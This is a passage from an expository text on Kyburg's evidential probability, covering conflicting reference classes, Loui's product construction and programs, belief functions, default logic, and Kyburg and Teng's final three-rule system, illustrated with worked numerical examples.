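| Class | Share with the target property | Result |
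|---|---|---|
| A | [0.10, 0.20] | loses to C, its subclass |
| B | [0.30, 0.40] | conflicts with A and is not a subclass of it |
| C | [0.15, 0.45] | used |

The interval for B lies inside the one for C and is much narrower, so B would normally be the better choice. B conflicts only with A, which we have already rejected in favor of C, but the program still returns [0.15, 0.45]. It is hard to see why a statistic we have rejected as too general should stop us from using a precise one.

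### The Nixon diamond

Suppose person 18 is both a Quaker and a Republican, and that 90% of Quakers and 20% of Republicans are pacifists. None of Kyburg's principles applies, because neither group contains the other, we don't know how this person was chosen, and we have no samples to compare. Researchers on default reasoning call this problem the *Nixon diamond*, after Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican.

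We want to know the share of pacifists among Republican Quakers. As with the balls that were both large and wooden, the two percentages place no limit on this share, because a small overlap could consist entirely of pacifists or contain none. Pollock shows in *Probable Probabilities* that this holds generally. Given the probability of P among Q's and among R's, the probability calculus allows the probability of P among things that are both Q and R to take any value from 0 to 1.

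The size of the overlap between two classes can limit the possible percentages within it. If there were 1,000 Quakers and 500 of them were Republicans, at most 100 of these could be non-pacifists, so at least 80% of the Republican Quakers would be pacifists. The two percentages alone don't give such a bound, but Loui notes that we can compute one, with some work, if we know how far the classes overlap.

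In the 1980s the theory gave the interval [0, 1] for person 18. Kyburg found it "not entirely unreasonable" that conflicting information should leave us ignorant. But he also thought we can sometimes do better, though he doubted that any completely general procedure would be credible.

### Loui's product construction

Loui's procedure, which Kyburg endorsed for several years, combines two conflicting reference classes into a new one. In the Mets example, the share of wins lies in [0.4, 0.8] for home games and in [0.3, 0.7] for games in which Hernandez bats. The procedure pairs every home game with every Hernandez game. If the exact shares of wins were x for home games and y for Hernandez games, the Mets would win both games in a share xy of the pairs, lose both in a share (1 − x)(1 − y), and win only one in the rest.

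The next game belongs to both classes, so we can pair it with itself. The Mets can't both win and lose it, so this pair is one of those in which the two results match. Among the matching pairs, the share in which the Mets win both games is

g(x, y) = xy / (xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)) = xy / (1 − x − y + 2xy).

The Mets will win the next game if and only if this pair is a double win. By the equivalence condition, g(x, y) is a candidate for the probability that they will win.

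Since g increases with both x and y, we can apply it to the ends of the intervals. The lower ends give 0.12/0.54, or about 0.22, and the upper ends give 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. Under Loui's rules, the new class displaces the two classes we built it from wherever it conflicts with them. Statistics on home games in which Hernandez bats could still prevent us from using it, but if our only interval for those games is [0, 1], there is no conflict. The probability of a win is then [0.22, 0.90] instead of [0, 1]. For person 18, the construction gives 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69.

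Pairing games is only arithmetic, but treating the next game as a typical member of the matching pairs is an assumption. Kyburg showed what this assumption involves in *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating*, while discussing Arthur Dempster's rule for combining separate items of evidence. In his example, which he owed to the computer scientist Jerry Feldman, 70% of the soft berries and 60% of the red berries in an area are good to eat. For a soft red berry, Dempster's rule gives 0.42/0.54, or about 0.78, which is also g(0.7, 0.6). Kyburg found this figure intuitively appealing, but the two percentages alone are compatible with any share of good berries among the soft red ones, from 0 to 1.

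Kyburg gives three conditions that together produce 0.78: half of all the berries are good, softness and redness are independent among the good berries, and the same holds among the bad ones. He recognizes the first as the old "principle of indifference," which gives equal probabilities to alternatives when we have no reason to prefer one.

This condition has a large effect. If we keep the two independence conditions but let a share b of all berries be good, the odds that a soft red berry is good are

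(0.7/0.3) × (0.6/0.4) × (1 − b)/b.

| Share of all berries that are good | Share of soft red berries that are good |
|---|---|
| 20% | 93% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 80% | 47% |

If 80% of all berries are good, softness and redness both count against a berry, and a berry with both features is less likely to be good than one with either alone. If only 20% are good, both features count in its favor. Loui's formula gives 78% whatever the overall share. Knowing that share would not help, because the specificity rule sets aside statistics about berries in general.

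### Giving up the product

Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg report that they changed their minds about the product construction while writing and testing their program, mainly because they had found clear-cut counterexamples. One of the program's test runs shows the kind of result that troubled them. After a subclass displaces one of an object's four classes, the remaining three have the intervals [0.50, 0.54], [0.10, 0.53] and [0.10, 0.60]. The original procedure combines them into [0.012, 0.665], which extends below 0.10 and above 0.60 even though the share in every class lies between those limits.

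The source of the trouble is easiest to see when the classes agree. Suppose that 10% of the balls in an urn are red, and that the share is also 10% among heavy balls and among zinc balls. Neither weight nor material seems to matter, so most people would say that a heavy zinc ball has a 10% chance of being red. But g(0.1, 0.1) is 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%, because the formula starts from one half and counts each 10% as separate evidence against red. In the original procedure, the 1.2% replaces the 10%, since the product class takes priority over the classes that make it up. An alternative setting of the same program avoids this result by building products only when classes conflict, but the formula still starts from one half.

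In 1991 Kyburg turned to the *cover*, the smallest interval that contains all the intervals in a given set. As Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg describe his view, the strongest interval we can justify is the narrowest cover that conflicts with none of the original intervals.

| Statistics | Theory in the 1980s without products | Loui's product | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacifists: 90% of Quakers, 20% of Republicans | [0, 1] | 0.69 | [0.2, 0.9] |
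| Mets wins: [0.4, 0.8] of home games, [0.3, 0.7] of Hernandez games | [0, 1] | [0.22, 0.90] | [0.3, 0.8] |
| Good berries: 70% of soft ones, 60% of red ones | [0, 1] | 0.78 | [0.6, 0.7] |

The cover still gives true bounds on the frequency in a real class. If the Mets win between 40% and 80% of their home games, they also win between 30% and 80% of them. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg therefore say that any of the classes whose intervals it covers can serve as the reference class. The change from the earlier definition is that we deliberately use a weaker statement about that class than the strongest one we know.

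The cover does not limit the share of wins in home games with Hernandez. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg concede that set theory supports no useful bound on it. They defend the cover by saying that conflicting evidence should weaken a conclusion, and that the cover weakens it without making it useless.

That is a sensible defense when one class has a high frequency and the other a low one, as with Quakers and Republicans. It is less convincing when both features point the same way. If half of all berries are good, softness and redness each raise the chance that a berry is good. Someone with reason to think that they do so independently would put the chance for a soft red berry above 70%, which is the cover's upper limit. The cover makes no allowance for the combined effect of the two features, though the product construction assumes too much about how evidence combines.

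The cover helps with the sudden jumps that troubled Kyburg in 1988. In his example of heavy zinc balls, a tiny change in the statistics for red could widen the probability from [0.499, 0.501] to [0, 1]. If the intervals are [0.497, 0.500] for zinc balls and [0.499, 0.501] for heavy ones, the cover is [0.497, 0.501], only slightly wider than [0.499, 0.501]. But this works only because both intervals are narrow. If the interval for zinc balls is instead [0.100, 0.501], it contains the one for heavy balls, and the probability is [0.499, 0.501]. If its upper end then drops to 0.500, the two intervals conflict, and the probability becomes [0.100, 0.501].

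### Red, soft berries on a rainy day

Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg thought that the cover rule gave vague statistics too much influence. In a longer version of Feldman's example, a hungry agent has some red, soft berries that come from this region and were picked on a rainy day. The agent has four statistics on how many berries are good to eat, but knows nothing about how the classes they describe are related.

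| Class | Share that are good to eat |
|---|---|
| Berries from this region | [0.70, 0.75] |
| Soft berries | [0.35, 0.45] |
| Red berries | [0.70, 0.90] |
| Berries picked on rainy days | [0.30, 0.50] |

The interval for red berries contains the one for the region, and the interval for rainy days contains the one for soft berries. Every other pair conflicts. The cover of the two narrowest intervals is [0.35, 0.75], but Kyburg's 1991 rule doesn't allow it because it conflicts with the interval for red berries, which goes up to 0.90, and with the interval for rainy days, which goes down to 0.30. Kyburg's answer is [0.30, 0.90], the only cover that conflicts with none of the four intervals.

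Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg's algorithm removes the vaguer statistics first:

1. Take the narrowest interval, [0.70, 0.75] for the region, and cross out every interval that contains it. This removes red berries.
2. Take the narrowest interval that remains, [0.35, 0.45] for soft berries, and do the same. This removes rainy days.
3. When no intervals remain, return the cover of the ones taken. Here that is [0.35, 0.75].

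They argue for the narrower answer on the grounds that weak evidence shouldn't undermine a stronger conclusion it is consistent with. The figures for red berries are consistent with those for the region, but less precise. In another of their examples, the intervals are [0.3, 0.4], [0.0, 0.5], [0.4, 0.7] and [0.4, 1.0]. Kyburg's rule returns [0, 1], so the two vague statistics make the two fairly informative ones useless. The algorithm returns [0.3, 0.7].

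The two procedures give the same answer when no intervals conflict, when no interval lies inside another, or when the narrowest intervals are at the extreme ends of the whole range. In every other case, the algorithm's interval is at least as narrow as Kyburg's and never conflicts with it. The difference can affect what the agent should do. If eating the berries is worthwhile only when they have at least a one-in-three chance of being good, the algorithm's [0.35, 0.75] supports eating them, while Kyburg's [0.30, 0.90] does not settle the question.

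Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg explain the algorithm by imagining several people who have each seen only some of the statistics. One has seen the figures for the region and for red berries, and settles on [0.70, 0.75]. Another has seen the figures for soft berries and for rainy days, and settles on [0.35, 0.45]. The algorithm's answer is the narrowest interval that both can accept. But Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg point out that neither person would hold such an opinion after learning what the other knew.

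The agent in the example knows everything that both people know. It also knows that the figures for the region and for red berries describe different frequencies. For example, 72% of the region's berries and 88% of red berries might be good. Nothing the agent knows makes the region a better guide to these berries than their color. The algorithm uses the region's figure only because someone has measured it more exactly, and so it discards the possibility that red berries are more often good than the region's berries as a whole. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg acknowledge that deleting statistics conflicts with the ideal of using all the available information.

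## Programs that look for the reference class, from 1986

Once the body of knowledge is fixed, applying Kyburg's rules requires no judgment, so a computer should be able to do it. In 1986, Loui described a first program that applied them. He wanted to find out which parts of the theory such a program needs, which parts it can compute, and which are "philosophical fat."

To find the probability of a statement, a program has to do the following:

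1. Find equivalent statements of the form "this object has that property."
2. Collect the classes to which the object belongs, according to the body of knowledge.
3. Find the narrowest interval that the body of knowledge supports for the share of each class with the property.
4. Check which of these intervals conflict.
5. For each conflict, check whether one class displaces the other, usually because it is a subclass.

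### Five statements about a factory

Suppose an old machine in a factory stops during the night, and we want to know whether the mechanic will order a new seal. The knowledge base contains the equivalence that the mechanic will order a seal if and only if a pump fault caused the stoppage. It also contains the following four statistics.

| Class of stoppages | Share caused by pump faults |
|---|---|
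| At night | [0.50, 0.55] |
| All stoppages | [0.30, 0.38] |
| Old machines | [0.60, 0.70] |
| Old machines at night | [0.52, 0.80] |

The program first replaces the question about the seal with one about the pump. This stoppage belongs to all four classes. Loui's algorithm queues the classes with the narrowest interval first, as in the table, and compares the class at the front with all the others.

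1. Night stoppages conflict with all stoppages, but they are a subclass, so the program deletes "all stoppages" from the queue. They also conflict with stoppages of old machines, and neither of these classes contains the other. Night stoppages therefore fail.
2. "All stoppages" would have been next, but it is gone, so the program takes old machines. These conflict with night stoppages and fail for the same reason.
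3. Old machines at night conflict with night stoppages and with all stoppages, and displace both. Their interval contains the one for old machines, so there is no conflict there. The program stops and returns [0.52, 0.80].

The first step can safely delete a class that loses to a conflicting subclass, because that class can never supply the answer, even if the subclass also fails. But as in the test of the 1990 shell program, a displaced class can still prevent the program from using other classes. The figures for night stoppages are the only reason the program can't use the more precise figures for old machines.

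### Where the time goes

Comparing two intervals takes a little arithmetic, but showing that one class lies inside another may take a proof. Loui found that most of the computation went into finding the candidate classes and working out which displaced which, both of which rely on set theory. His algorithm therefore looks for a conflict first and attempts a proof only if it finds one. In the factory example it needs at most six proofs, while testing each class against every other in both directions would take twelve. Kyburg's definition also requires a check that the displaced class doesn't displace the one that displaced it. Loui says a program can usually skip this check, because two classes don't displace each other in real knowledge bases.

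Loui's program worked backward, starting from every class with statistics on the target property. It tried to prove that the case belonged to each class, and then tried to prove which classes lay inside which. After building it, Loui preferred to work forward from the case. A program that starts with "old machines at night" can follow the known inclusions to "night stoppages" and then to "all stoppages." Each class it reaches is a candidate that contains the earlier classes on that path, so the program doesn't have to prove those inclusions separately.

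Loui also found that he could do without much of the logic. His program could search for equivalent statements, but he came to regard this as a convenience, since a user can ask about the pump directly. This concession matters because Kyburg relied on equivalences to argue that every statement has a probability based on statistics.

Complicated classes, such as those in the product construction, were easier to handle if someone gave them simple names and entered their relations to other classes by hand. Loui also considered an even simpler language, in which one class counts as a subclass of another only if its name adds properties to the other's name. "Old, night" is then a subclass of "night," which a program can detect by comparing the names. But someone has to write the inclusions into the names, so penguins must be called "bird, penguin" before the program can treat them as birds.

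Loui concluded that Kyburg's system works as intended with conflicting and incomplete evidence, but that it lacks "locality." A relevant fact may lie anywhere in the database, and it is hard to prepare for this. Suppose today is Monday, and someone adds to the factory's records that pump faults cause between 40% and 60% of Monday stoppages. The new interval conflicts with [0.52, 0.80], and neither class contains the other. All five classes now fail, and unless the program can build a product class, the answer widens to [0, 1]. Loui thought the system promising for diagnosis and identification, "where time is not as important as error," but less suitable for processing a lot of information quickly.

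### Belief functions

Some designers of vision systems and other programs were using a different kind of interval, based on the *belief functions* that Glenn Shafer had developed from Dempster's work. A belief function distributes a total *mass* of 1 over sets of possibilities. Mass on a set supports the set as a whole without favoring any of its members. The lower end of a statement's interval is the belief in it, which is the total mass on sets in which every possibility makes it true. The upper end is its *plausibility*, which is 1 minus the belief in its negation.

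Kyburg compared this approach with sets of probability functions. He proved that every belief function gives the lowest values of some convex set of probability functions. But the lowest values of a convex set don't always form a belief function, as an example he got from Seidenfeld shows. Someone either tosses a fair coin twice, or draws a coin from a bag in which 40% of the coins have two heads and 60% have two tails, and tosses that one twice. We don't know how often people do each.

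| Result | Lowest probability |
|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss | 0.40 |
| Tails on the second toss | 0.50 |
| Both | 0 |
| At least one of the two | 0.75 |

For a belief function, the last figure would have to be at least 0.40 + 0.50 − 0 = 0.90. Sets of probability functions can therefore represent some states of knowledge that belief functions can't.

Kyburg then compared what happens when we learn that a statement T is true. Let Bel(S|T) and Pl(S|T) be the belief and plausibility of S after an update by Dempster's rule, and let P range over the matching set of probability functions, all of which give T a positive probability. Then

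min P(S|T) ≤ Bel(S|T) ≤ Pl(S|T) ≤ max P(S|T).

The interval from Dempster's rule always lies inside the one from conditionalizing the whole set, and it can be narrower. Kyburg showed that this also holds for uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in bad light of what may be a squirrel on a barn roof.

He illustrates the difference with an urn of iron balls. By the figures in his table, 10% of the balls are white and not magnetic, and 20% are white and magnetic. A further 20% might also be white and magnetic, but might not be white at all. Someone draws a white ball. Dempster's rule treats the undecided 20% as white and magnetic, so the probability that the ball is magnetic is 0.40/0.50, or exactly 0.8. If we conditionalize the set instead, we have to allow for the possibility that none of the undecided balls are white. The probability could then be as low as 0.20/0.30, and the interval is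 [0.67, 0.8]. (Kyburg gives the lower end as 0.5, which doesn't match his table.)

Suppose a ticket costs 75 cents and returns a dollar if the ball is magnetic. Under Dempster's rule, a person who wants to maximize expected winnings has to buy it. The other method gives an expected result between a loss of about 8 cents and a gain of 5, so the person may either buy the ticket or decline. Kyburg doubted that a rule for weighing evidence should settle this, since many people think principles of evidence should be separate from principles of decision.

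Kyburg's theorem doesn't concern his own rules for choosing reference classes, and he says he isn't recommending the conditionalization of sets in general. He also couldn't object to an interval only because it is narrower than the one this method gives, since his own rules give a narrower one for Smith's black ball. The better objection to Dempster's rule, from Feldman's berry example, is that it hides its assumptions.

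Belief functions can also require many more numbers than probability functions. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, so a single probability function needs 16 numbers, but a belief function may need a mass for each of the 65,536 sets of combinations. Kyburg adds that intervals or sets of probability functions are just as demanding unless someone finds a systematic way to supply the numbers.

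### A betting test on a computer network

In *Evidential Reasoning in a Network Usage Prediction Testbed* (online 2013), Loui compared Kyburg's rules with Dempster's rule and several simpler methods on real data. He recorded the state of a computer network at the University of Rochester at several hundred random times, and usually gave each program sixty of these snapshots. He then gave it a few facts about a new snapshot, for example that it came from a weekend and that the users Marsh and Cox were logged on, and the program had to bet on whether Jackson was logged on too.

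To apply Kyburg's rules, Loui turned the counts into intervals, usually at the 90% level. In his illustration, Marsh and Cox were both logged on in four of the earlier snapshots, and Jackson was also logged on in one of those four. The interval for that class was [0.06, 0.63]. In a typical bet, a program could pay 1 unit for the chance to win 10, offer someone else that bet, or abstain. It abstained if its interval contained 0.1, the probability at which the bet is fair.

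Eight people who used the network answered the same forty questions from their own experience. The table gives the results for some of the methods and for the person who won the most. The yield is the amount won divided by the total amount won and lost.

| Method | Net winnings | Yield | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule, all classes | 172.5 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Average over the most specific classes | 160 | 0.82 | 0 |
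| Kyburg's rules | 136.5 | 0.84 | 6 |
| Average over all classes | 136.5 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Dempster's rule, most specific classes | 126.5 | 0.90 | 13 |
| Best human subject | 57 | 0.85 | 24 |

All seven methods that Loui tested won more than any of the people, including Loui. One reason is that people misjudged what they had seen. Most overestimated how often the user responsible for backups was logged on while a backup was running, although backups ran much longer than his sessions.

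The ranking of the methods depends on the measure. Net winnings favor a method that always bets, because any bet with a better than even chance of being right is worth making if there are many of them. The yield favors methods that abstain when unsure, and sorting by yield would largely reverse the order. Loui also warns that he didn't apply Dempster's rule as Shafer recommends, since he combined overlapping samples as if they were separate evidence. The rule's first place in this table is therefore weak evidence of how good it is.

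In 1,650 further bets, Loui varied the number of facts the programs learned about each snapshot. Relative to the best method, the net winnings of Kyburg's rules were 2% higher with eight facts than with three, and 8% higher with sixteen. No other method improved steadily. Averaging over the most specific classes brought almost no improvement, so the gains from Kyburg's rules are not clear evidence for the value of specificity. Loui also ran 750 bets at odds close to the average of the methods' probabilities, which made the choices harder. In these bets, Kyburg's rules won 85% as much as the best method.

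Loui tentatively concluded that Kyburg's rules were not responsible for the success, since several quite different methods also beat the people. This seems right. The test shows that a program can make money using the rules on small, untidy samples, but a plain average over the most specific classes made more money.

### Tweety and the penguins

Researchers in artificial intelligence wanted programs that conclude "Tweety flies" from "Tweety is a bird," but withdraw it when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. A logic in which new premises can remove old conclusions is called *nonmonotonic*. According to Kyburg, people working on such logics assumed that statistics could seldom support these inferences, partly because they felt that "typical" and "frequent" mean different things.

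Kyburg's theory produces this behavior without a special logic. In *Probabilistic and Non-Monotonic Inference* (online 2013), he supposes that the evidence includes the statements that almost all birds fly and that no penguins do. If we add that Tweety is a bird, the probability that she flies is high enough for us to accept that she does. If we then add that she is a penguin, specificity makes penguins the reference class, and we replace "Tweety flies" with "Tweety doesn't fly," without having to list penguins as an exception to a rule about birds. Fahiem Bacchus also uses statistics to justify such inferences in *Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds* (online 2013), where Tweety probably flies if, as far as we know, she is a randomly selected bird.

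The acceptance level matters here. A die will probably not show a six, but Kyburg doesn't want us to infer that it won't. We should say only that the probability of another number is about five sixths.

Some generalizations about what is typical concern kinds, not individuals. Almost all mammal species bear live young, which gives us reason to expect this of an arbitrary female but not of an arbitrary mammal, because half of all mammals never give birth. Kyburg handles this with his Bayesian principle by treating species as urns, and the platypus as an unusual urn. He had not seen the principle in discussions of nonmonotonic inference and thought it belonged there.

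### Default rules from statistics

Raymond Reiter's *default logic* is one of the best-known nonmonotonic systems. A default rule might be that if x is a bird, and nothing we have concluded implies that x can't fly, we conclude that x flies. If we add a similar rule that penguins don't fly, the logic allows two sets of conclusions about a penguin, one in which it flies and one in which it doesn't. We want the rule about penguins to take precedence. But if we replace "penguin" with "animal" in the second rule, we want the rule about birds to take precedence, even though the two pairs of rules have the same form.

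Researchers often adjusted default rules until they gave the expected answers. In *Evaluating Defaults*, Kyburg and Teng object that this requires knowing the answers first, and they derive the rules from statistics instead. They fix a tolerance for error, δ, and a finite set of objects, then consider every interpretation of the language over those objects that fits what we know. A default rule is acceptable if, whenever it applies, its conclusion is false in at most a fraction δ of these interpretations.

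Suppose δ is 0.1 and between 90% and 95% of birds fly. The rule that birds fly is then acceptable, with an exception for penguins. If we know only that between 50% and 100% of red birds fly, this interval contains the one for birds, so the rule also covers red birds. But if we know that between 50% and 93% of red birds fly, the intervals conflict. Red birds then become another exception, and we draw no conclusion about whether a particular red bird flies.

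The same method handles another standard example, in which most adults have jobs and most students don't. Each class becomes an exception to the rule about the other, so we conclude nothing about whether adult students have jobs. These exceptions follow from the statistics and the relations between the classes, which answers the complaint about adjusting rules by hand. They also have the sharp boundaries of Kyburg's theory. If the lower limit for red birds is 50%, we conclude that a red bird flies when the upper limit is 95%, but not when it is 94%.

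### Statistical default logic

Ordinary statistical inference can also take the form of default rules. Kyburg and Teng first proposed this in 1999, according to *Statistical Defaults and Paraconsistency* (Wheeler 2002). By default, we conclude that a sample is representative unless there is some sign of bias. Even a randomly selected sample can show such signs. In Wheeler's example, a random sample of shelled walnuts happens to come entirely from the bottom of a barrel. Anyone who knows that broken pieces settle there knows the sample is a poor guide to how many of the walnuts are broken.

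Reiter's rules cannot express how often an inference of this kind goes wrong. Wheeler's *statistical default logic* therefore attaches an upper limit on the probability of error to each rule. Wheeler and Pereira (2004), in *Epistemology and artificial intelligence*, give the example of a sample of students with a mean height of 195 cm. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a known spread, the rule lets us conclude that the mean height of the whole student body is within 1.96 standard deviations of 195 cm, with at most a 5% chance of error. A second measurement, a faulty tape measure or slouching students, for example, can block this conclusion. We would also withdraw it if we learned that the sample was the basketball team.

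The limits on error add up when one conclusion serves as a premise for the next. If a conclusion with a limit of 0.02 is a premise for a rule with a limit of 0.03, the result has a limit of 0.05. Someone who tolerates no more than 0.05 can't use that result in another uncertain step. The logic therefore tracks the number of uncertain premises, as Kyburg's way of accepting statements requires.

Wheeler and Pereira show that existing methods of *logic programming*, in which a programmer states rules and the computer works out what follows, can compute the conclusions of a restricted class of default rules. They report a similar result for an important part of statistical default logic. But these methods don't give a computer a way to choose reference classes. The rule about heights applies only if we have no other statistics that would lead to a conflicting conclusion. To check this, a program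 would still need the kind of search that took up most of the computation in Loui's program.

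## The final system of Kyburg and Teng, 2001, and its logic

Kyburg and Teng gave the theory its final form in their textbook *Uncertain Inference* (2001). They reduced the rules for conflicts to three and stated them for a formal language, so we can ask which general principles of reasoning the theory obeys.

### Statistical statements

In this language a statistic has the form

%x(τ(x), ρ(x), [l, u]).

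A statistical statement has a formula ρ that describes the reference class, a formula τ that describes the target property, and an interval [l, u]. It means that the share of objects satisfying ρ that also satisfy τ lies between l and u. For example, if ρ(x) is "x comes from this supplier" and τ(x) is "x fails within a year," then the statement with the interval [0.10, 0.20] means that between 10% and 20% of the supplier's parts fail within a year.

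The variable can also stand for several objects at once. Kyburg gives the example that "longer than" is almost always transitive, meaning that in at least 90% of the triples in which x is longer than y and y is longer than z, x is also longer than z. The objects come from a finite set, so every proportion is a ratio of two counts. A statistical statement is true if at least one object satisfies ρ and the ratio lies in the stated interval.

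The language has one list of predicates for building target formulas and another for building reference formulas. This blocks spurious inferences, such as the one about Flint the dachshund. If "lives less than twelve years" is only on the target list, nobody can use the class of Flint and all the dachshunds that die young as a reference class. Kyburg and Teng also keep to a part of first-order logic that is *decidable*, which means that a mechanical procedure can always settle whether one formula follows from others. A program like Loui's, which spent most of its time searching for proofs, would at least be sure to finish.

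Someone still has to draw up the lists, and the choice can affect the probability. Two people with the same counts may disagree because only one of them allows "installed in winter" in a reference formula.

A statistic is a *candidate* for the probability of S if, for some object a, the body of knowledge K contains "S if and only if τ(a)," "ρ(a)" and the statistic itself. These are the first three conditions of the 1974 definition. Three rules for choosing among the candidates replace the fourth, which required the object to be a random member of its class.

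### Richness, specificity and strength

Suppose we want the probability that a particular machine part will fail within a year. We know its supplier and design, and that someone installed it outdoors in winter. Only this supplier makes parts of this design, so they are a subclass of the supplier's parts.

| Class | Share that fail within a year |
|---|---|
| Parts from this supplier | [0.10, 0.20] |
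| Parts used outdoors | [0.15, 0.40] |
| Parts from this supplier used outdoors | [0.05, 0.60] |
| Parts of this design | [0.25, 0.30] |
| Parts installed in winter | [0.32, 0.45] |

We apply the rules in a fixed order.

We apply the rule of *richness* first. If two statistics conflict, and one comes from a full joint distribution while the other comes from a marginal one, we disregard the marginal one. A joint distribution covers several quantities together, and a marginal one covers only some of them. This rule replaces Kyburg's Bayesian principle, under which statistics on picks of an urn and a ball together overrode the statistic for all the balls in a room. It is also the kind of rule needed to handle Seidenfeld's example of the mean and the median. None of the five statistics on the part comes from such a joint distribution, so richness removes none of them.

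Under *specificity*, if two of the remaining statistics conflict and we know that one class lies inside the other, we disregard the statistic for the wider class. The figures for the supplier and the design conflict, so we disregard the supplier's. We keep the figure for outdoor use. The supplier's outdoor parts are a subclass of all outdoor parts, but their interval contains the one for all outdoor parts, so the two statistics do not conflict.

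*Strength*, which Kyburg also calls precision, applies to the intervals that remain. A *difference set* is a non-empty set of these intervals that contains every remaining interval that conflicts with any of its members. Including one interval therefore means including every interval that conflicts with it, then every interval that conflicts with those, and so on. Each difference set has a cover, and the probability is the shortest of these covers, called the *minimal cover*.

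Without the winter figure, three intervals remain, each inside the next: [0.25, 0.30], [0.15, 0.40] and [0.05, 0.60]. None of them conflict, so the interval for the design forms a difference set on its own, and the probability of failure is [0.25, 0.30].

The winter figure, [0.32, 0.45], conflicts with both the design figure and the outdoor-use figure. Any difference set that contains one of these three must now contain all three.

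| Difference set | Cover |
|---|---|
| Outdoors, design, winter | [0.15, 0.45] |
| Supplier and outdoors | [0.05, 0.60] |
| All four | [0.05, 0.60] |

The probability is now [0.15, 0.45], six times as wide as before. The winter figure triggers the widening and supplies the upper end, but the lower end comes from the figure for outdoor use. That figure had no effect before because it doesn't conflict with the figure for the design. It affects the result now only because it conflicts with the winter figure. Without the outdoor figure, the probability would be [0.25, 0.45].

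Strength amounts to the cover rule that Kyburg had adopted in 1991, so a small change in a statistic can still make the probability jump. If the upper end of the winter figure were 0.40, the probability would be [0.25, 0.40], but if it were 0.41, the probability would be [0.15, 0.41]. For the original five statistics, Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg's algorithm would give [0.25, 0.45].

Two different covers never tie, because the covers of any two difference sets are nested. To see why, suppose that some interval in the second set extends beyond the cover of the first. It can't conflict with any member of the first set, or it would belong to that set and lie inside its cover. It therefore contains every member of the first set, and so contains the whole cover. This is why Teng and Wheeler, in *Robustness of Evidential Probability*, can also describe the probability as the intersection of all the covers.

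Teng and Wheeler follow the book, in which we disregard one of two conflicting statements. In their 2008 account, Haenni and colleagues instead delete the losing statement from the difference sets, and for technical reasons they say that an interval conflicts with itself. They also swap the letters for the two classes between the formula for specificity and the sentence that explains it, which can confuse readers about which class takes precedence. In both versions of the rules, the narrower class displaces the wider one.

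The new system also removes an oddity of the older programs, in which a displaced statistic could still block others. In the factory example, we now disregard night stoppages before we look for difference sets, and the answer is [0.60, 0.70] instead of [0.52, 0.80].

### Support models

In logic, a *model* is one complete way things could be. It specifies which objects each predicate applies to and which object each name refers to. Kyburg uses models to explain what the intervals mean. Each statistic that remains after all three rules have been applied has a set of *support models*. These are the models in which the statistic is true, the object belongs to the reference class, and S is true if and only if the object has the target property.

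Suppose there are 20 parts of this design, and we ignore the winter figure so that only the figure for the design survives. Between 25% and 30% of the parts fail, which means five or six. The support models differ in which parts fail and in which of the 20 is ours. Our part fails in 25% of the models with five failures and in 30% of those with six. If we count all the models equally, our part fails in 2/7 of them, or about 28.6%. This is closer to 30% than to 25% because there are more ways to choose six parts out of 20 than five.

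The theory is *sound* in that, if Prob(S, K) = [l, u], the share of support models in which S is true lies between l and u. The theory doesn't use the figure of 28.6%, which depends on the number of parts and on how we weight the arrangements. Any weighting of the two cases gives a share between 25% and 30%, whereas Carnap's probabilities changed with the weights he chose.

With the winter figure included, three statistics survive, and each has its own support models. The share of these models in which the part fails lies in [0.25, 0.30] for the design, in [0.15, 0.40] for outdoor use and in [0.32, 0.45] for winter, so it always lies in the cover. We have to leave out the figure for the supplier's outdoor parts, since it would allow a share of 0.55. Kyburg's definition excludes it by requiring a statistic to survive the strength rule as well as the other two.

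The support models satisfy only part of what we know. For example, the support models for the design include some in which our part was never outdoors. If we kept only the models in which everything in K is true, the part would fail in some definite share of them, but we don't know that share. One remedy is to assume that a subclass we have no information about has the same share as the wider class. *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference* (2013) attributes a version of this idea to Bacchus and rejects the assumption as generally unwarranted.

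The soundness result therefore leaves open what share of parts of this design fail when people install them outdoors in winter. The true share could be 5% or 90%, well outside the range of 15% to 45%. The result also gives no independent reason to trust direct inference, because our part is each of the 20 equally often in the count of models. Someone who doubts that statistics for a class are a guide to one of its members will also doubt that this count is a guide.

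### What new evidence can do

In Kyburg and Teng's system, a new premise can change which statistics survive, and therefore change the support models. For example, adding one more statistic to the first four on the part can narrow the probability, widen it or move it elsewhere. This differs from deductive logic, where a new premise can only rule out models, so whatever followed before still follows.

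| Added to the first four statistics | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | [0.25, 0.30] |
| Parts from the same batch: [0.27, 0.29] | [0.27, 0.29] |
| Parts installed in winter: [0.32, 0.45] | [0.15, 0.45] |
| Parts of this design used outdoors: [0.45, 0.50] | [0.45, 0.50] |

The batch figure lies inside all the surviving intervals, so it forms a difference set by itself. The figure for parts of this design used outdoors conflicts with both the figure for the design and the figure for outdoor use. It displaces them because its class is a subset of each of theirs.

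Losing evidence can also have indirect effects. If we withdraw the figure for the design, nothing displaces the supplier's figure any more. The supplier's figure then conflicts with the figure for outdoor use, so the probability becomes [0.10, 0.40].

Teng and Wheeler work out some general conditions of this kind. They write that adding a statistic leaves the probability unchanged if the new interval doesn't conflict with it. This is true if the new interval contains the old probability, but the batch figure lies inside [0.25, 0.30] and changes the probability without conflicting with it. Their next case, a statistic inside all the relevant intervals, is the same kind of exception.

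A very specific statistic can make a conflict between others harmless. Suppose we have all five original statistics and then learn that between 35% and 38% of parts of this design fail when used outdoors and installed in winter. The new statistic displaces the one for the design. Its interval lies inside those for outdoor use and for winter, so it conflicts with neither. The probability is therefore [0.35, 0.38], even though the statistics for outdoor use and winter still conflict with each other.

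The algorithm that Haenni and colleagues give for strength goes wrong in this case. It repeatedly discards the widest interval as long as that interval contains all the others. When no interval contains all the others, it returns the cover of those left, which here is [0.15, 0.45]. It never checks whether a narrow interval in the middle is a difference set by itself, so a programmer would do better to work from the definition.

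### Which rules of reasoning hold

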